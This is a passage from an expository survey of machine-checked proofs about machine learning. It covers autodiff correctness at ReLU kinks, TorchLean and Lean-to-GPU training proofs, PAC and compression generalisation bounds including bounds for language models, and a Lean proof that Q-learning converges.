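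Another difficulty is that many networks use functions with kinks. The most common is ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no derivative at x = 0, so software libraries substitute a value, usually 0. This can give the wrong derivative even for a function that has no kink. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but at x = 0 automatic differentiation returns 0.

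Mathematicians had proved that such errors are confined to a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen real number has zero probability of causing one. Lee (2023), in *Reasoning About Floating Point in Real-World Systems*, pointed out that this does not rule out errors at every number a computer can represent, because those numbers form a finite set, which also has measure zero. Lee gave an example of a program that computes x plus a constant but has a hidden kink at each of these numbers, so automatic differentiation returns the wrong derivative for every input the computer can represent.

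Automatic differentiation is much more reliable on ordinary networks. Lee proved that if every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation is correct wherever the network has a derivative. When a neuron's input is exactly at the kink, changing the neuron's bias can move the input off it in either direction. If the network still has a derivative there, its output must be insensitive to that neuron, so backpropagation multiplies the library's arbitrary choice of derivative at the kink by zero. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has no biases, so the theorem does not cover it.

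Even with biases, some parameter settings give a network no derivative. Lee proved that their share of all settings is at most

(total number of kinks) / (number of values a parameter can take).

For a network with a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 0.02% of parameter settings. At those settings, automatic differentiation with the usual choice for ReLU still returns a limit of true derivatives at nearby points. A 16-bit parameter has only 65,536 possible values, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The bound also counts all settings equally, but training might reach the ones it covers more often than others.

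Lee's theorems allow rounded parameters but assume that automatic differentiation itself makes no rounding errors, an assumption that matters in practice. In an earlier experiment that Lee discusses, the choice of ReLU's derivative at zero never affected the gradient in 64-bit calculations, but it often did in 32-bit or 16-bit calculations, in some cases at every setting sampled.

Rounding inside the calculation makes a general guarantee impossible without further conditions. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, proved that for almost any choice of outputs and gradients, some floating-point network has exactly those outputs while automatic differentiation returns exactly those gradients. The gradients are with respect to the network's inputs rather than its parameters. A network could classify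 every image correctly while its computed gradient was zero for every image. Park and colleagues constructed these networks specially and did not show that training would produce them, but any theorem about floating-point gradients needs assumptions that exclude them, such as limits on the size of the weights.

### TorchLean

Certigrad had to assume the calculus results that its proofs relied on. Newer systems can use Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for Lean that defines derivatives and proves their properties from Lean's basic axioms.

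One of these systems is TorchLean, whose programs resemble those of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The main theorem about gradients in *TorchLean* covers any graph of operations on real numbers whose backward rules are all correct. If the graph computes a function G, backpropagation at an input x returns

DG(x)ᵀ · s,

where DG(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and s assigns a weight to each output. For a loss, which is a single number, setting s = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. The theorem concerns graphs without random draws, so it does not replace Certigrad's result about averages.

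The assumption about the backward rules needs its own proofs. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, Lean has checked the derivative for all 166 numerical inputs of TorchLean's operators that take a fixed number of inputs. Where necessary, the proofs assume conditions such as a nonzero divisor. For ReLU at zero, they record only the value the program returns. The software also rejects trivially true certificates, such as one stating that a backward rule equals itself.

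When TorchLean runs on a CPU, Lean code computes the operations and their gradients. On a GPU, Lean code selects the backward rules and their order, but LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch, does the arithmetic. No Lean proof covers LibTorch. TorchLean can also import a PyTorch model and check the structure of the resulting graph, but this doesn't prove that the graph matches the original Python program.

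TorchLean also has tools for rounding. One proves bounds on an operation's rounding error, and another reproduces 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, so theorems can be proved about it. The second can be slow. In one experiment, a stage of training a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

TorchLean's example models are small. Its *text models* describes a miniature transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, that learns from a file of Shakespeare's writing one byte at a time. A typical run takes 300 steps. The command for it is named gpt2, but *Model Zoo Deep Dive* explains that the model is not OpenAI's GPT-2. It also states that not every example has been fully verified. TorchLean can also check properties of trained networks, which is a separate problem.

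### From Lean to the GPU

Brett Koonce's project is narrower than TorchLean but has trained larger networks. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) reports proofs for five complete image classifiers: ResNet-34, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-Tiny. For each, Lean has checked that the backward pass computes the transposed derivative of the whole network over the real numbers, with no axioms beyond Lean's own.

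A second set of theorems connects this mathematics to the program that the GPU runs. Lean represents each training step as a data structure that lists its operations, and Koonce proved that the parameter updates in this structure are the correct gradient descent steps. A small printer converts the structure into text, which Google's XLA compiler turns into GPU code. The printer, the compiler, its supporting software and the rounding to 32-bit numbers are in the trusted base.

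The proofs also exclude inputs where the function has no derivative. Mathlib defines the derivative as zero at such points. If one neuron in a ReLU layer has an input of exactly zero, Mathlib's derivative of the entire layer is zero, whereas the GPU program returns zero only for that neuron. Koonce's theorem about ReLU assumes that no neuron's input is exactly zero.

Koonce also tried to bound the rounding errors. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the book that accompanies the project, compares proved bounds with measurements for a network of about 670,000 parameters that classified 97.8% of MNIST digits correctly. The theorems assume that each basic operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, which is true of normal 32-bit arithmetic except for extremely small numbers.

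| Rounding error in | Proved bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output scores | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
| The gradient with respect to those scores | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| A last-layer weight after one step | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The bounds are sound but mostly useless. No weight in the network exceeded 0.6 in size, so an error of 1.25 would be larger than any of them. The bounds are loose because they assume that every rounding error is as large as possible and that all the errors are in the same direction. Koonce also checked 29.5 million neuron inputs and found none where rounding had changed the sign, which would have wrongly switched a ReLU on or off.

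Because the proofs do not cover the compiler or the hardware, Koonce compares the results with those of JAX, another Google library. These comparisons have found problems. An earlier release of *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* reports a bug in the code that sets the initial weights. The gradient theorems could not have revealed it, because they hold for any weights, including badly chosen ones.

The project has trained all five networks on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-34 classified 74.14% of the test images correctly and ConvNeXt-T 82.15%, both within 0.2 percentage points of the same networks trained in JAX. Training took weeks on four consumer graphics cards. In an earlier version with ten categories, ResNet-34 had 21.3 million parameters and ViT-Tiny 5.5 million. Both are far larger than any example in the previous section but far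 smaller than GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

### Correct gradients and bad models

Correct gradients do not guarantee that training converges, as the toy loss showed. Koonce proved that a step with a slightly inaccurate gradient still lowers the loss if the loss is smooth enough, and proved the smoothness condition for a linear classifier. This result covers only one step, and showing that SGD converges over many steps requires separate proofs with their own assumptions.

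Koonce's results show how much accuracy can vary. On Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 reached 89.96% accuracy and ViT-Tiny only 68.61%, although the proofs cover the gradients of both. In another demonstration, a network learned to recognise plant diseases from laboratory photographs of leaves. It classified 99.57% of the laboratory test images correctly, but only 17.80% of photographs taken in the field.

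## Decision stumps: proving that a learner will do well on new data

A model trained with correct gradients to a low training loss can still mislabel new data. Learning theory offers guarantees about accuracy on new data, and some of the simplest are for decision stumps, models that compare one number with a threshold.

Tassarotti and colleagues use the example of a blood test. Patients have a disease if the level of some protein in their blood is at most t, and are healthy otherwise, but nobody knows t. A scientist measures the protein in n random patients with known diagnoses and has to choose a threshold t̂ for diagnosing future patients. The learner sets t̂ to the highest level among the sick patients in the sample, or to 0 if there are none.

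The PAC guarantee for this learner has several parts, and their order matters:

- for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number n such that,
- for every distribution of protein levels and every true threshold t,
- with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n patients,
- the model mislabels a new patient with probability at most ε.

The same n works for every distribution, so the scientist can calculate it without knowing anything about the population. The failure probability δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, while ε limits the share of future patients that the model gets wrong. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, up to one scientist in a hundred would end up with a model that is wrong more than 5% of the time, and could not tell this from the sample.

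### Why 93 patients are enough

The learner's threshold t̂ never exceeds t, because every sick patient in the sample has a level of at most t. The model's only possible mistake is therefore to call a sick patient healthy, which happens when the patient's level is above t̂ but not above t. If at most a fraction ε of the population is sick, the error cannot exceed ε.

Otherwise, choose a level θ such that exactly a fraction ε of the population lies between θ and t. If the sample includes even one patient from this interval, t̂ is at least θ and the error is at most ε. A random patient misses the interval with probability 1 − ε, so all n patients miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). This is no more than δ if

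n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this is 4.605/0.05, or about 92.1, so 93 patients are enough. Using (1 − ε)ⁿ directly lowers the number to 90.

The coin learner needed 1,060 tosses for the same ε and δ, because its formula divides by ε² instead of ε. The stump learner needs less data because it relies on the strong assumption that some threshold labels every patient correctly. If a clerk records one healthy patient with a very high protein level as sick, the learner raises t̂ to that level, and more data can only raise it further. Agnostic PAC learning, a more general definition, drops the assumption and compares the learner with the best model in the class, but the number of examples it requires usually grows with 1/ε².

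### The step that textbooks left out

The proof above has a gap, because the level θ may not exist. Suppose the laboratory rounds its readings to whole numbers, t is 7, and 20% of patients have a reading of exactly 7. Any interval that ends at 7 then contains at least 20% of the population, so none contains exactly 5%.

Tassarotti and colleagues found this mistake in two standard textbooks, which prove a two-dimensional version of the result. A third textbook defines θ correctly but leaves out the proof that it works. The theorem itself is true, and all three books prove it again later from more general results.

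The corrected proof defines θ as the highest level for which the interval from θ to t, including θ, contains at least a fraction ε of the population. The interval without θ then contains at most ε. In the example, θ is 7. The interval with θ contains 20% of patients, so the sample is likely to include one of them. If it does, the model makes no mistakes, because the interval without θ is empty. Proving both bounds for every distribution was the hardest part of the work in Lean.

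The Lean proof keeps three kinds of reasoning apart.

The probability argument uses only two facts about the learner, that t̂ is never above t and that it is never below the level of any sick patient in the sample. Both have short proofs. Any other learner with these properties has the same guarantee, but the argument does not cover a learner that puts t̂ halfway between the levels of the sick and the healthy patients, because t̂ could then exceed t.

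**Measurability.** Probability theory cannot consistently assign a probability to every set of real numbers, so a complete proof has to show that each set it uses is measurable, meaning that it has a probability. One such set contains all the samples that lead to a bad model. Textbooks usually skip these proofs, which took up about a quarter of the Lean development. There is also no standard way to define measurable sets of functions, so Tassarotti and colleagues wrote a learner that returns the threshold, which is a number, rather than a classifier, which is a function.

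The remaining part, on probability, constructs θ and bounds the chance that every patient misses the interval. Mathlib had no probability library at the time, and Tristan and colleagues report that building one took about 2,500 lines.

The published paper also shows that a formal theorem can differ from its description, which Lean does not check. In Lean, a sample with index n contains n + 1 patients, and the theorem requires n to be greater than ln δ/ln(1 − ε) − 1, which means 90 patients for the numbers above. The description in ordinary mathematical notation keeps the −1 but counts only n patients, so it would allow 89. With 89 patients the chance of failure can be 1.04%, slightly above the permitted 1%.

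Lean cannot run this learner because the learner works with exact real numbers. However, the learner is unusually close to a program that could run, since it only compares numbers, which computers do without rounding, and the theorem already covers rounded readings.

### MLCert: a bound for a trained network

A decision stump has one parameter, and the proof about it depends on how its learner works. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved a more general bound in Coq and applied it to neural networks. Their system, MLCert, accepts networks trained in TensorFlow.

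Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that someone chose before seeing the data. A learner chooses its model afterwards and may pick one that happens to suit the sample. For example, if 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. It would be a mistake to pick that person's coin and conclude that it always lands heads.

The simplest remedy is to add up the failure probabilities of all the models that the learner could have chosen. If there are M of them, the chance that any model's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

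M · exp(−2ε²n).

Bagnall and Stewart's two networks classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and have one hidden layer of ten neurons. One network uses two bits per weight and the other uses 16. The two-bit network's 7,940 weights and four 16-bit scaling numbers take up 15,944 bits, so M is 2 to the power 15,944. With 240,000 training images and a failure probability of one in a billion, the formula gives ε = 0.152.

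| | 2-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network in bits | 15,944 | 127,104 |
| Accuracy on 240,000 training images | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy on 40,000 test images | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Proved accuracy, from the training images | 77% | 53% |
| Proved accuracy, from the test images | 91% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its bound from the training images is much worse because there are far more possible 16-bit networks. The bounds from the test images do not depend on the network's size.

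The theorem treats TensorFlow as an arbitrary function from training sets to weights. A bug in TensorFlow could therefore produce a bad network but not make the bound false. The measured accuracy, however, is part of the trusted base, because unverified code feeds in the images and averages the results. Bagnall and Stewart also assumed two textbook inequalities as axioms.

### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

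Counting models doesn't work when the parameters are real numbers, because M is infinite. A class of models can still have uniform convergence, meaning that with enough data, the training and test averages are close for every model in the class at once. So whichever model the learner picks has a small generalisation gap.

Rademacher complexity measures how much data this takes. Assign +1 or −1 to each training example by tossing a fair coin, and find the function f in the class whose values best match these random signs. The complexity R is the average, over all samples and signs, of the best match:

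R = E[ max over f of |(1/n) Σ σₖ f(xₖ)| ].

Here σₖ is the sign assigned to example xₖ. If the functions return +1 or −1 and the class can produce every pattern of signs on the sample, R is 1, its highest possible value. A class with only a few functions usually matches random signs poorly, so R is close to 0.

The link to new data comes from imagining a second sample of the same size. The average over this second sample can stand in for the unknown true average. Both samples come from the same source, so swapping the kth example of one with the kth example of the other does not affect the probabilities. Each swap reverses the sign of one difference, which is how random signs enter the proof. Splitting the result into one sum for each sample gives an average worst gap of at most 2R. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies when no single example can change the result much, then shows that the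 worst gap is rarely far above its average. If every function's values lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ every gap is at most

2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Sonoda and colleagues proved all of this in Lean and applied it to linear predictors, which multiply each number in an input vector by a weight and add up the results. If the weight vector has length at most W and the input vectors have length at most X, then R is at most XW/√n, however many numbers each input vector contains. With X = W = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, every predictor's average output on the sample is within about 0.05 of its true average. Bounding the error also requires relating the loss to the output.

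The project took more than two years of mostly manual work. Measurability was again an obstacle, because the largest gap over infinitely many functions might not be measurable. Sonoda and colleagues solved this for functions that vary continuously with their parameters. Their theorem therefore applies to most neural networks with a bounded loss, but it is useful only if someone can show that R is small.

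In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a larger library of about 30,000 lines of Lean. People planned the proofs and the AI agent Claude Code wrote most of the details, over about 500 hours of supervised work. Three of the statements they set out to prove were false but passed several rounds of the AI's own checks. People found the mistakes by constructing counterexamples.

Their library reaches two actual learners, least-squares linear regression and a version that limits the total size of the weights. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise of variance σ², they proved that the average squared error is at most

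C₁σ²r/n

with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), where r is the number of independent input variables. This bound shrinks with 1/n rather than 1/√n because the proof considers only functions close to the true one, instead of the whole class.

However, the theorem only establishes that suitable constants C₁ and C₂ exist, so nobody can use it to calculate how much data to collect. It also bounds the difference between the model's predictions and the noise-free values at the training inputs, not at new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a textbook result that extends such bounds to new inputs.

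### Why these bounds fail for large networks

For the 21.3-million-parameter version of ResNet-34 in the previous section, with 32 bits per parameter and a million training images, the counting formula gives an ε of about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, a term that *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines as placing only a trivial limit on the error. Rademacher complexity often gives vacuous bounds too. Experiments in 2016 showed that standard image classifiers could fit completely random labels, and R is close to its maximum for a class that can do this.

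These bounds have to cover every network that the parameters could describe, including those that memorise noise. Compression bounds instead give better guarantees to simpler models. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that describes every possible model as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A model with an L-bit description gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ of the total failure probability δ. The shares add up to at most 1, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share gives

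test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This bound is the same as the MLCert bound if every description has the same length. But if training happens to produce a network with a short description, this bound can be small even if the network has billions of parameters.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to learners that return a probability distribution over models. The bound grows with the difference between that distribution and a prior, which is a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Only the prior has to be fixed in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that any procedure can be used to select the model.

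### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. It treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, this approach requires compressing the models so heavily that they write poor text.

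Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text, but it also weakened the guarantee. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the bound holds each training passage fixed and covers only a fresh draw of the next token, not new passages.

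*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the token bound and works through a typical case. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and compresses to 3 bits per parameter. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. The bound adds about 1.8 nats, which raises that number to about 45. Random guessing corresponds to 50,000, so the bound is far from vacuous, though still quite loose.

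*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds for billion-parameter models. It describes a network by how to retrain it rather than by its parameters. A student model generates candidate training texts from random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A stronger teacher model picks one, the student trains on it, and the process repeats. Anyone with the list of picks can rebuild the student exactly, so the list is a complete description of it. When the two models nearly agree, almost any candidate is suitable, so recording the pick takes very few bits.

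For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the description takes about 1 bit per parameter. With the round numbers from the case above, this reduces the gap to about 0.7 nats, compared with about 2.1 nats for 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. Larger models also need fewer bits per parameter, so the bounds improve with scale. If that trend continued indefinitely, the gap would shrink to zero.

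These bounds apply only to the student, though someone might want to deploy the teacher. Qiu and colleagues also calculate the description's length without producing the description, because finding the picks could take an impractical amount of computation.

The description can be much shorter when the data affect only part of a system. If developers fine-tune an existing model on new data, they need to describe only the change to its parameters, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If they only choose a prompt, they need to describe only the prompt. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap is at most 0.11 with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01. With 100 examples the bound is 1.05, which is vacuous, but a prior that gives more weight to plausible prompts can lower the bound for those prompts. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation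 Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a tighter PAC-Bayes bound to language models that grade answers.

### Why not just test the model?

A held-out test set usually gives a much tighter bound. Each test example is like a coin toss that lands heads if the model is wrong, so the calculation for the coin learner applies unchanged. With 99% probability, the error rate on 1,060 test examples is within 0.05 of the model's true error rate, whether the model is a stump or a network with a trillion parameters.

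But a test result is available only after training, and it may be bad. With the stump theorem, the scientist knows before anyone takes a blood sample that 93 patients are enough to guarantee that the model will probably be good. Compression bounds do not have this advantage, because they depend on the training error and the length of the description, which nobody knows until training is over.

Test sets also use up labelled data, which may be scarce, as Bagnall and Stewart point out. They stop being independent if developers use them to choose between models. Picking the best of 1,000 finished models with the same 1,060 examples widens the margin from 0.05 to 0.076. If developers keep adjusting their models in response to the results, this correction no longer applies.

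Current bounds for large language models are mainly useful for explaining why training works. Finzi and colleagues note that the measured gap between training and test loss is usually extremely small when a model sees its data only a few times. A bound of 0.7 nats adds little to that measurement, but it helps explain why models with billions of parameters do not simply memorise their training text.

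### When the new data are different

All of these guarantees, including those from test sets, assume that future data come from the same source as the sample. The stump theorem holds for any distribution of patients, as long as the training patients and the new patient are drawn from the same one.

Suppose the scientist's model has an error of 5% at one hospital, and another hospital starts using it. If every patient there has a protein level between t̂ and t, the model is wrong every time. A limit on how much the mix of patients differs would preserve part of the guarantee. For example, if no group of patients is more than three times as common at the new hospital as at the first, the error there is at most 15%. Someone would have to justify that limit with evidence about the new hospital. The limit would not help if the new hospital's equipment gave higher readings, because the correct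 threshold would then be different.

The plant-disease network in the previous section had this problem. Its test accuracy was a good estimate of its accuracy on laboratory photographs but not on photographs taken in the field. Similarly, a bound on how well a language model predicts its training text does not cover its conversations with users.

Bagnall and Stewart list this kind of drift among the limitations of MLCert, along with attackers who alter the training data or interfere with the sampling. The assumption can also fail without an attacker or a change of setting. A learner that chooses actions affects what data it receives next, so its training examples are usually not independent draws from one fixed source.

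## Q-learning: proving convergence when experience is random

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, observes the rewards that follow, and uses them to choose better actions. One of the oldest methods is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. There is now a machine-checked proof that it converges, even though its training examples are not independent.

The standard model of a learner's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight.

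For example, suppose a machine is either good or worn, and at each step its owner can run it or repair it. Let γ be 0.5.

| State and action | Reward | Next state | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 4 | good or worn, equally likely | 6.4 |
| Good, repair | 0 | good | 3.2 |
| Worn, run | 1 | worn | 2.6 |
| Worn, repair | 0 | good | 3.2 |

The true value of a state-action pair is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the owner takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Running a good machine earns 4 and leads to a state worth 6.4 or 3.2, which are equally likely, so its value is 4 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 6.4. The owner should repair a worn machine, even though running it earns more immediately.

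Q-learning does not need to know the probabilities. It keeps a table q with an estimate for every pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α(r + γ max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)).

Here α is the step size, and the maximum is over all actions b. The update moves the entry towards the target r + γ max q(s′, b). Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is 0.5. If the owner runs a good machine and it wears out, the target is 4 and the entry rises to 2. If the owner then repairs it, the target is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the entry for repairing a worn machine rises to 0.5.

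The step sizes have to shrink because the table never settles if they stay constant. Even when every entry is exactly right, the target for running a good machine is 7.2 if the machine stays good and 5.6 if it wears out, so the next update moves the entry from 6.4 to either 6.8 or 6.0.

### Why the samples are not independent

Suppose the owner chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. This rule for choosing actions during learning is called the behaviour policy. Under it, the machine is good two-thirds of the time in the long run. Each sample depends on the one before, because the machine will be worn at the next step with probability 1/2 if it is worn now, but only 1/4 if it is good now.

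The samples are not identically distributed either. A machine that starts good is good with probability 1 at the first step, 0.75 at the second and 0.6875 at the third. This probability approaches 2/3, and the difference shrinks by a factor of four at each step. The starting state therefore soon hardly matters, and the convergence proof relies on this.

### Dvoretzky's theorem

Q-learning is a form of stochastic approximation, a method Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951 for finding an unknown value through repeated noisy corrections. The coin learner from the first section is another example. It can update its estimate after each toss by p̂ ← p̂ + α(x − p̂), where α is the step size and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, p̂ is always the fraction of heads so far.

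Robbins and Monro required the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. The first condition prevents the step sizes from shrinking so fast that the learner stops short of the correct value. With step sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 58% of the initial error would remain forever, even without noise. The condition on the squares limits the total effect of the noise.

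In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky proved a more general theorem. It splits each new estimate into a part Tₙ that the history determines and a noise term that averages zero given the history. The noise terms must have a finite total variance, and the limit x* must satisfy

|Tₙ − x*| ≤ max(aₙ, (1 + bₙ)|xₙ − x*| − cₙ),

where the numbers aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are non-negative, aₙ tends to zero, the bₙ have a finite sum and the cₙ have an infinite sum. So, apart from the noise, each step either lands within a shrinking distance of x* or moves closer by cₙ, with a small allowance for expansion. Under these conditions, the estimates converge to x* with probability one, which mathematicians call almost sure convergence.

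Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, proved this theorem in Coq, partly because it can be used to prove that Q-learning converges. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, proved it in Isabelle. Both followed a short paper proof by Derman and Sacks. Chevallier found that the paper proof used several results without mentioning them. A textbook proved one of these only for independent random variables, so Chevallier had to prove a version for dependent ones.

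Chevallier also defined Q-learning in Isabelle and described a proof of its convergence as "very close". Shangtong Zhang argued in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) that a substantial gap remained. In older versions of Q-learning, the step size for a state-action pair depends on how often the learner has visited that pair, so Dvoretzky's theorem applies easily. Most current versions use a single sequence of step sizes for the whole table. Each entry then uses only some of those step sizes, and a convergence proof has to show that they still sum to infinity. This is true under moderate assumptions, but Zhang considered it hard to formalise.

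### The theorem in Lean

Zhang instead took a different route and completed the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges. The theorem has four conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The behaviour policy never changes.
- The state-action pairs form an irreducible and aperiodic chain.
- The step size at step t is (t + 2)^(−ν), for some fixed ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

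Under these conditions, every entry in the table converges almost surely to its true value.

A chain is irreducible if every pair can eventually lead to every other. An owner who never repairs the machine violates this condition, because a worn machine stays worn and the learner never learns the value of a repair. A chain is aperiodic if its returns to a pair are not restricted to multiples of some number of steps greater than one, such as every second step. The owner who tosses a coin satisfies both conditions.

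The theorem applies to exact real numbers and an infinite run. On a computer, rounding would eventually erase the shrinking updates. In the machine example with ν = 0.8 and 32-bit arithmetic, an entry near 6.4 would stop changing after roughly 140 million steps.

### An average step plus noise

The proof starts by splitting each update into two parts:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + αₜ(f(qₜ) − qₜ) + αₜ · noise.

Here f(q) is the average table that an update with step size 1 would produce if samples occurred at their long-run frequencies. The noise is the difference between the actual sample's effect and this average.

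The average step reduces the error. If every entry is wrong by at most e, the maximum over actions is also wrong by at most e, so the average target is wrong by at most γe. Suppose a pair accounts for a fraction w of all steps. Its entry in f(q) is then wrong by at most (1 − w)e + wγe. The rarest pair improves the least, so f multiplies the largest error by at most

γ′ = 1 − w(1 − γ),

where w is now the rarest pair's share. With the coin-tossing owner, each pair involving a worn machine accounts for one-sixth of the steps, so γ′ is 11/12.

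To combine this with the noise, the proof needs a measure of error that has a gradient. The largest error has a kink, and so no gradient, wherever two entries tie for the largest. Zhang therefore used half the square of the p-norm of q − q*, where q* is the table of true values. The p-norm raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the pth root. It is at least the size of the largest entry and, for n entries, at most n^(1/p) times that size.

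This extra factor uses up some of the improvement. The average step is certain to reduce the new measure if

1 − γ′(|S||A|)^(1/p) > 0,

where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. For the machine, which has four pairs, p = 16 is enough. With 100 pairs and γ′ = 0.99, p must exceed 458. Even this is optimistic, because with 100 pairs γ′ can be as low as 0.99 only if γ is zero, which means that the learner ignores future rewards. If γ is 0.9 and all 100 pairs are equally common, γ′ is 0.999 and p must exceed 4,602.

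The program never computes this norm, so such a large p does not affect it. A bound on how fast the program learns would depend on p, though, because the measure curves more sharply as p grows.

### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Suppose for now that the samples are independent draws with the long-run frequencies. The noise then averages zero given the past. If φₜ is the measure of error at step t, there are positive constants c and C such that, once the step sizes are small enough,

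E[φₜ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 − cαₜ)φₜ + Cαₜ².

The first term on the right reflects the progress of the average step. The second accounts for the curvature of the measure and the variance of the noise. An unlucky sample can still increase the error, so the proof has to show that such increases do not prevent convergence.

Robbins and Siegmund published a theorem for this kind of sequence in 1971. Its proof can be short in this case. Add to φₜ all the allowances that are still to come:

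Uₜ = φₜ + C(αₜ² + αₜ₊₁² + …).

This is finite because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. The inequality above then gives

E[Uₜ₊₁ | past] ≤ Uₜ − cαₜφₜ.

So U never rises on average, and it is never negative. By a theorem of Joseph Doob's, any such sequence converges almost surely. The remaining allowances shrink to zero, so φ converges too. The average decreases in U cannot add up to more than its starting value, so the sum of all the αₜφₜ is almost surely finite. If φ approached a positive number, that sum would be infinite, because the step sizes have an infinite sum. Therefore φ converges to zero.

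Zhang proved this special case in Lean. The general theorem also allows the error to grow by a small percentage at each step, provided these percentages have a finite sum. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) states the general theorem in full.

### Grouping steps into blocks

With real experience, the noise does not average to zero given the past. For example, if the machine is worn now, the next update can change only the two entries for a worn machine, but the long-run average puts two-thirds of its weight on the entries for a good machine.

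Zhang dealt with this using a technique from *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The technique groups consecutive steps into blocks and treats each block as one large step, whose size β is the sum of the step sizes in the block.

Most of the dependence averages out within a block. If the machine is worn at the start, its probabilities of being good at successive steps are 0, 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on, instead of 2/3. These shortfalls add up to 8/9, so starting with a worn machine reduces the expected number of visits to the good state by less than one, however long the block is.

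The proof compares each sample's actual effect with a prediction based on what is known at the start of the block. The differences average to zero, as the Robbins–Siegmund argument requires. Two errors remain, because the predictions differ slightly from the long-run average and the table changes during the block. Zhang proved that their total is at most a constant times β². Errors this small don't need to average to zero, because the inequality already allows for them through the term Cαₜ², which becomes Cβ² for a block.

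This requirement is why ν must exceed 2/3. Since the starting state makes a difference of about one visit, the error in the predictions is roughly the size of one step, t^(−ν). For this to be at most a constant times β², β must be at least about t^(−ν/2). But the sum of β² over all blocks must also be finite. Each step adds about t^(−ν) to its block's β, so it adds about t^(−ν) × t^(−ν/2) = t^(−3ν/2) to the sum of β². That sum is finite only if 3ν/2 exceeds 1. With ν = 0.8, suitable blocks around the millionth step would contain about 250 steps.

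Qian and colleagues describe the limit of 2/3 as an artefact of their method. They also proved convergence on paper for ν = 1, and Zhang expected that proof to be straightforward to formalise. Zhang finishes by showing that the table cannot change much within a block, so convergence from block to block implies convergence at every step.

### A thousand lines for one equation

The predictions within a block come from an equation that most papers would use without comment:

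E[G(q, Yₜ₊ₖ) | history up to t] = Σ Pᵏ(Yₜ, y) G(q, y).

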